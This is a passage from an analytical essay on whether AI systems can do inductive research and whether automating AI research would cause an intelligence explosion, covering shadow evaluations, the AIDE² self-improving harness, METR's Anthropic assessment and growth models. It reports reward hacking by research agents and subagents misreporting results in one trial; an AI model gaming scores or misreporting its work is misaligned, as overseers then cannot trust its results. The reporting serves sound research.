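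This reverses the traditional division of labour, in which people have the ideas and machines check them. It also counts against the Reaction Wheel essay's prediction that AI systems will never find a fundamentally new method. A defender of the essay could reply that people had already stated the problem precisely and knew what a solution would look like. Finding a new idea for a known target is easier than noticing that a field needs a new concept, and even ARC Prize's planned test of invention will probably have to give models a target.

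### A disputed discovery in biology

CRISPR is a defence system in bacteria that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 hours of agent time, which is as many hours as one person works in ten years of full-time work.

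Biologists often infer such systems from patterns in DNA. If the same few genes repeatedly appear side by side in distantly related bacteria, they probably work together. But biologists can't tell from the pattern what the system does, and as of early October nobody knew the function of this one. Finding out takes laboratory experiments, which are much slower than a database search.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater degree than Anthropic suggested. In the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's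 AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot read them.

Two groups searching for the same kind of pattern in DNA could easily find the same thing, so the overlap is weak evidence of a leak. It also doesn't matter for the induction premise who was first. If the agents found the system without help, they made the inference, just as a student who works out a known theorem has still done the mathematics. Human guidance would matter much more. If someone told the agents which family of genes to examine, they had far less to search, and a human may already have made the most difficult inference. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the agents' instructions and a complete record of their search.

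### What the successes leave out

A single real discovery proves that AI systems can make discoveries, but it is poor evidence of how often they succeed. If a company gave its best model 1,000 open problems and the model solved three, the public would hear about three successes, just as it would if the company had tried only five problems. No success rate is available for the discoveries. The diagnosis study does provide one, 83%, because Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases and counted the failures.

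People also choose the problems, and sometimes they have to insist that the AI work on them. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither result affects any system now in use. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts, in which a researcher complains that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The researcher also refused to let the model switch to other targets. The model could make progress but misjudged its chances. Deciding which problems are worth attempting also takes inductive judgement, and in this case the researcher judged better than the model.

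Finally, most of these answers were quick to check. A short program confirms the seeds, Lean confirms a proof, and the case file contains the diagnosis. Quick checks let a system succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works and the system tests them one after another. If each check takes a second, finding a good idea takes about 17 minutes on average. If each check is a week-long training run, as it can be for agents that do AI research, it takes about 19 years.

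## AI systems doing AI research

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends more on AI systems' ability to do AI research than on their ability to do any other inductive work. Much of this research can't be checked quickly. Published trials describe in detail what AI agents did, but they cover few problems. AI companies also release figures on their own research, which cover far more work in much less detail.

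### Two questions from unpublished papers

Most trials give an agent a research task with an automatic score, such as making a small language model train faster. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. But the tasks leave out much of the inductive work, because someone has already decided what to measure. A few developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where acceptance depends partly on luck. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

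In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a third method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's answer like a conference submission.

One question was whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can get worse without warning when new patients differ from earlier ones. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the right answers and goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

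Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The model had $3,000 for reasoning, further credit for renting GPUs, and access to the web. Kirgis and colleagues extended its deadline from five days to six. It could get feedback on its drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and a subagent that saw only the finished paper.

The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

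The agents' engineering was much better than their research. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

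The agents went wrong when they started testing those hypotheses. The personality agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The alarm agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction after that.

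The experiments behind these decisions were small and relied on hand-picked or artificial data. Bayes' rule shows why that matters. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment detects a working idea only 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the chance that the idea works falls only to:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

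A negative result from a larger experiment that detects a working idea 90% of the time would lower the chance that the idea works to about 10%. An agent that abandons an idea after a negative result from the small experiment discards an idea that is almost as promising as it was before.

In about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. It made nearly the same point as Nguyen, that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not support such a general conclusion. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not change course. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

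Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

### A second model, and the limits of the trial

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent improved on the first by finding a dataset in which real conditions had changed. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had too little left to test the best one on a large scale. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new.

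The trial used only two papers, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the answers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the researchers who designed the trial are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. A software bug reset the OpenClaw sessions 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they could not report that they had no answer. More time would probably not have helped them, since they left much of their budget unused, although the original papers took months.

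A bigger reason for caution is that the research failures could also be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 only two months later. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They could not test Fable 5 in the first trial because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Of the four criteria, the agents did best on range, since they came up with sensible hypotheses about two unfamiliar problems. They had mixed success on economy, because they drew conclusions from few observations but didn't recognise when they had too few. They revised individual hypotheses too readily but hardly revised their overall plans. Their main weakness was choice of evidence, because they picked experiments that could not settle the question even though they had the money for better ones.

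An agent that drops ideas after one failure can do well in ARC-AGI-3's grid games, but this habit is harmful in research, where a good idea often fails its first test.

### An agent that rewrites its own harness

Agents do much better when every attempt gets a score. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that works in a loop:

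1. A research agent receives a program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model. It edits the program until a fixed budget runs out.
2. A second agent reads the research agent's code and past results, and rewrites the code.
3. The rewritten research agent attempts the same tasks with the same budget.
4. If its solutions do better on hidden data than those of the best agent so far, it takes that agent's place.

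The language models inside the agents stay the same throughout, so any improvement comes from the harness.

In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Its average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The gains were among the largest on a benchmark that involved speeding up or improving the core of a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem that did not appear among the original tasks.

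The most interesting rewrite for induction changed how the agent decides when to try something different. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final agent switched between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewriting. Every five steps, it also tried to improve its best solution with a different strategy. Such a rule might have helped the agents in the shadow evaluations, which kept polishing papers that their reviewers kept rejecting. But the rule requires a score after each attempt to show which strategies are working, and the question about personality traits had no such score.

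The rewrites also seem to have reduced reward hacking, although nobody had selected them for this. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small pieces of code and checked whether the gains remained when the code ran as part of real model training. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent.

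For a loop to sustain itself, a better research agent must also be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with an agent from halfway through the run. It did the rewriting in one set of runs and the engineers' agent did it in another, with both starting from the same code. After 50 steps, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about half as many steps, but each agent had only three runs, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. AIDE² therefore shows that a loop can improve a research agent, but doesn't establish that the improved agent is better at running the loop.

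### An audit of self-improvement claims

Many other researchers now claim to have built self-improving systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. They recorded which tests each study reported:

| Test | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes | 54 of 90 |
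| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | 33 of 90 |
| Two or more full reruns with independent evaluation | 20 of 90 |
| Earlier and later versions of the improvement method, with the same starting point and budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improvement method |

Independent evaluation matters because a loop can appear to improve through luck alone. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that make no difference, and each score contains some random noise. The first change beats the original score half the time. The second is the best so far a third of the time, the third a quarter of the time, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is:

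1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² also tried 99 rewrites. It accepted seven in its main run, two in another run and four in a third, so these counts alone are weak evidence that it improved. Its results on the four outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence, because lucky scores during the run would not carry over to new tasks.

The last row of the table is the most important for an intelligence explosion. A system may improve faster in later rounds because its improvement method has got better, or only because it has reached a stage where improvement is easier. A fair comparison would test the old and new methods on similar models. One of the four studies that made a proper comparison tested a system called MetaRSI. Its original improvement method raised a model's score by 4.9 points, and its updated method raised an identical copy's score by 7.2 points on the same budget. So AI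 systems have improved their own improvement methods at least on a small scale, but good evidence of this is rare.

A missing test doesn't mean the system would have failed it. The audit also contains errors, because an AI assistant did most of the first round of coding. In a random sample that people checked, independent evaluation was less common, at 45% of the self-improvement studies, and only 14% reported independently evaluated reruns. The true figures are therefore probably less favourable than the table shows.

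### Records from inside the companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it without human involvement.

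An AI rating its own role could easily exaggerate it. The measure also doesn't separate choosing a question from answering it. If a researcher spends ten minutes picking a question and Claude spends a week on the experiments, Claude counts as having led the task even though the researcher made the most important judgement. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but it may be mostly in the kind of work that the shadow-evaluation agents already did well.

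According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic has also tested judgement, by measuring how often models could pick a better next step in a research session than the one a person had chosen. Its best model did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comes closer to testing induction than the 26% figure does, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good direction for a project. The agents in the shadow evaluations chose many sensible next steps in projects that they should have restarted.

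Staff estimates of their own productivity are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, also reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. On one reading, this means AI helps as much as if employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judges that very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

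OpenAI's public figures mostly concern how much its researchers use AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites a September report from the company. The 10% of its researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 at the end of August. A sevenfold rise in spending could produce a much smaller rise in useful results. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page report on GPT-5.6's safety and abilities doesn't mention this.

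### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's methods. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

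The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this scale since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

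METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. Even METR's staff, who saw that evidence, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

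According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. But in an unpublished version of that report, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Doubled progress due to AI is one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

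If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough estimate:

1. Progress comes from better software as well as more computing power. If only software progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast.
2. Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in work must be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
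3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, but Cotra's estimate is very uncertain because each step relies on a simple model of how research works.

If Cotra's figure of a tenfold speed-up is right, it is some evidence that AI already helps with inductive work. If researchers used to spend 20% of their time deciding what to try and interpreting results, and AI now did everything else instantly, they would be only five times as fast. To be ten times as fast, they would need AI to speed up those judgements too, unless the judgements had taken no more than 10% of their time. METR's measurement doesn't settle whether AI helps with inductive work, because the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks and the faster progress came from people and AI working together.

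### Will success in mathematics carry over?

In November 2026 Patel argued that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems have rapidly become very good at mathematical problems with checkable answers.
2. They succeed through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields.
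3. Most progress in AI has come from similar work, and has needed little new theory.
4. So AI systems will soon be very good at AI research too.

Patel's main example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Several people had already recognised that attention was a good way to pass information across long sequences. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. An AI system that tirelessly tried such combinations might have found it.

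The example is less convincing than it looks, because researchers now know which ideas were worth combining. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other promising ideas, most of which did not work. Trying them all would have been expensive, so the researcher would have needed good judgement about which to try first.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, makes a related objection about mathematics. He accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proofs, but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that AI systems solved a famous open problem without this ability. He also thinks that good questions matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company will accept any method that improves its models, even if nobody knows why it works.

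This reply is strong where a company can measure success with little time and compute. AIDE² improved itself under those conditions, and its gains carried over to an unfamiliar problem. But the choice of a research question is harder to check, because a company may need months of work and a very large training run to learn that it has pursued the wrong idea. A model also gets far less practice at such choices, since each one takes so long to produce a result.

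How much this matters depends on what share of AI progress comes from open-ended research rather than from improving known scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the share. If most progress comes from improving known scores, agents could fail every shadow evaluation and still greatly speed up AI development.

AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing check. In the shadow evaluations, they took only minutes to find many of the same faults as the human graders. If their judgement is good, developers could use it to train models to choose better questions and experiments. But both papers deserved rejection, so the trial doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or simply reject nearly everything. An easy way to test this would be to have them review the human authors' own papers mixed in with the agents' papers.

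## Whether automated research would lead to runaway growth

According to the argument for an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating if AI systems learned to do every part of AI research as well as people do. But it might speed up once and then slow down, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, and researchers use growth models to estimate whether this would outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

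### How long each doubling takes

Most of the recent debate starts from a model by Eth and Davidson, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. They hold hardware fixed, so all progress comes from software, meaning everything except the chips, including training methods, data and harnesses. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company can get from the same chips. If it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers.

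The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research that anyone has done so far, not the amount per year. In other words, efficiency grows as cumulative research to the power r. The time between doublings follows in four steps:

1. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r). With r = 2, that is about 1.41.
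2. The next doubling starts from a total that is already 2^(1/r) times as large. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling there are twice as many AI researchers, so they get through research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

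| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | 1,023 years |

Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and the second ten take only about five weeks. With r = 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential, with a doubling every year. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

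How fast software improves depends on r and on the initial speed-up when AI systems take over the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to the model, includes both. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that a huge automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took six weeks, ten doublings would take about nine months with r = 1.2. Even with r = 0.5, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first three would take less than a year.

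### Estimates of r

A rough way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms across computing, in which the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year over a similar period. That gives r = 28 ÷ 7 = 4, though they advise readers to treat this figure with great caution. An estimate for image recognition was much lower, at about 1.4.

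These figures measure how much less computing power an AI system needs to reach the same performance, so they exclude changes that let it do something new, such as the extra training that turned GPT-3.5 into a useful chatbot. They also exclude most of the gains from better prompts and harnesses. Eth and Davidson think each omission could plausibly double r, and their best guess for r in AI software was between 1 and 4.

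Chan and colleagues then cut this estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the historical gains while computing power was growing fast. Each year, researchers could run bigger experiments and look for methods that work only in bigger models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low. A company that had to keep the same chips might find that many of its past software gains had depended on new hardware.

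Chan and colleagues also point out that existing estimates use training efficiency, which is how cheaply a company can train a model to a given standard. The size of the automated workforce depends more directly on how cheaply the company can run the model, and nobody knows whether research lowers running costs as quickly as it lowers training costs.

The remaining range for r is too wide to support a firm conclusion. A thousandfold gain takes a little over three years at r = 2 and a millennium at r = 0.5. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if AI systems fully automate the research and nobody intervenes, but they say we can't be confident either way.

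### Ideas that get harder to find

Chalmers assumed in *The Singularity* that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing their successors. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that evidence from other fields counts against this assumption. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first, leaving those that are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

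Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, so his objection doesn't require the induction premise to be false. It would still apply if a company had millions of excellent automated scientists.

His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the capacity of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold to keep up the pace. The r model already allows for diminishing returns like these. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they think these may be somewhat too high.

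Chips did not improve explosively, because faster chips did not do the research needed to improve them further. The industry had to find and pay more researchers, and it also had to build factories. An AI company that had automated its software research would need to do neither, so the history of chips doesn't show that its progress would slow down.

Thorstad has a better argument about how long fast growth can last. A 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which an AI system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects growth like this needs very strong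 evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations, that it will continue through many orders of magnitude.

Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. People differ widely in ability, and humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. If r stayed at 2 for ten doublings and then collapsed, software would by then be about a thousand times as efficient as it is now. There is no data on r at levels of efficiency nobody has reached, so this part of the disagreement rests mostly on judgement.

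### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use current data to ask whether better AI would be enough to speed up progress with no growth in staff or computing power. Their model has two loops. In one, existing software ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better software makes AI systems more capable, and those systems help improve the software. Progress accelerates by itself only if the two loops together make a 1% improvement in software raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

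One analysis measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same scale that METR used in its assessment of Anthropic. It calculates that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, and estimates that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the figure has been rising, and the analysis does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% estimate is based partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are unreliable because people judge their own productivity badly.

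The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that improvements get harder to find, and that a company needs exponentially more resources to maintain its present pace. Better AI might then only keep progress from slowing.

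Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' model, yet their own figures put the shortfall at a factor of only 15 ÷ 9, or about 1.7. Careful people can get such different results from the model because it is very sensitive to the data they put into it. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that everyone needs better data. Cunningham and colleagues list some data that companies could publish, such as the share of technical advances that come from AI and how research budgets are divided between people, data and computing power.

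Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. About six weeks later, METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This doesn't refute Naam's claim, because a useful tool can double the pace of research once without causing it to keep accelerating. The next few generations of models will provide better evidence. If each one speeds up research by at least as large a factor as the last, while staff and computing power grow no faster than they used to, the feedback loop is probably getting stronger.

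### Chips and experiments

Thorstad's other main objection is that AI progress depends on many components, such as search methods, computing power and storage, and that any one of them could hold back the rest. The most obvious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. If a company gained millions of automated researchers but no new chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

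Eth and Davidson offer several ways around this:

- *Cheaper experiments*: more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale.
- *Smaller experiments*: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- *Better experiments*: a large automated workforce could look for bugs before each run, choose the most informative tests, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear.
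- *Different research*: improving prompts and harnesses takes much less computing power than training new models.

Designing smaller or better experiments requires inductive reasoning. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial ran experiments too small to answer their questions, and a million agents like them would waste a lot of computing power. A shortage of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle if AI systems are bad at choosing evidence, and the two problems need to be assessed together.

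The elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, an AI company that can't buy more chips can make up for them with more research labour. If it is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. In their baseline model, the two inputs replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, the elasticity is close to zero.

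The answer again depends on whether small experiments are enough. If they aren't, experiments need more compute as models grow, and even brilliant researchers have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu had limited data and hope to follow up with randomised trials.

### The time for one round of improvement

Experiments and training also take time. Many of the fastest-growing curves in this debate are based on the assumption that AI systems benefit from each improvement immediately, but in practice a company may first have to spend months training a new model. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the "generation time" and shows that it makes a surprisingly large difference.

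Take the example with r = 2 and a first doubling in 12 months, but suppose the AI researchers can switch to better software only once a year. Between upgrades, they work at the same speed. Starting from an efficiency of 1, the results are:

| Time | Efficiency with continuous upgrades | Efficiency with one upgrade a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 years | 68 | 7.4 |
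| 4 years | Infinite since month 41 | 24 |
| 5 years | – | 140 |
| 7 years | – | 750,000 |

With yearly upgrades, growth is still faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because each upgrade adds a finite amount and only a finite number of upgrades fit into any finite period. The same holds if each upgrade takes a week or a second, as long as there is a minimum time that upgrades can't go below.

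Ord proves that growth reaches infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The rounds of improvement must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite, and capability must grow without limit over successive rounds. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no such date, however large the gain in each round. When the total is finite, even a small fixed gain in each round is enough. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions, because every doubling of computer speed also halves the time until the next one.

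Eth and Davidson suggested that training runs could get shorter too. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model three times as fast and the rest to make the model bigger. Ord doubts that this can continue indefinitely. Some of the loops that improve AI take seconds, such as revising a harness, while others take decades, such as designing a new kind of chip-making machine. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

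He thinks it plausible that growth would go through several phases. Progress would start at its human-driven pace and accelerate as AI systems shortened the generation time. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would continue at a high but steady exponential rate, then level off as the systems approached a limit. The chips, the type of algorithm or the available training data could set that limit, and it could be far below perfect intelligence.

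Without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a true runaway, in which a measure of AI capability becomes infinite. For example, a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after will never become infinite if that pattern continues, even though it looks like the start of runaway growth. Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence of a true runaway, and recommends that companies report their generation times.

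An intelligence explosion, in the sense of years of progress in months, doesn't require infinite growth. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* makes a similar reply to philosophical critics, accepting that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but arguing that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do enough, in a short time, to matter for safety. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, has come to doubt that safety debates should revolve around an explosion.

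### When part of the research stays at human speed

Eth and Davidson's model begins once AI systems can do all of the research, so it assumes the induction premise or some substitute for it. If AI systems lack part of the necessary inductive ability, people have to keep doing the work that requires it, which limits how fast the rest of the research can go.

Let h be the share of the work that stays at human speed, measured by how long it took before automation, and let the rest run s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then:

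1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of them choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI does the other 90 days' work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days. The whole project then takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast.

| Share at human speed (h) | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instant |
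|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If people still have to do half of the work, it hardly matters whether AI does the other half ten times as fast or instantly. In the doubling model, progress accelerates because every doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort. But if people's share of the work, h, stays at 0.1, research can never go more than ten times as fast as it did before automation. Near that limit, better AI adds almost no research effort, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. With r = 2, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, instead of 29% less time as in the doubling model. So an r above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion if people have to do even a small fixed share of the work.

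### Whether AI can work around the missing ability

Enough AI work can often replace the human part, though the formula assumes it never can. Where an experienced researcher can pick the best of ten ideas at a glance, a system with poor judgement can find it by testing all ten. AIDE² improved its harness in much this way.

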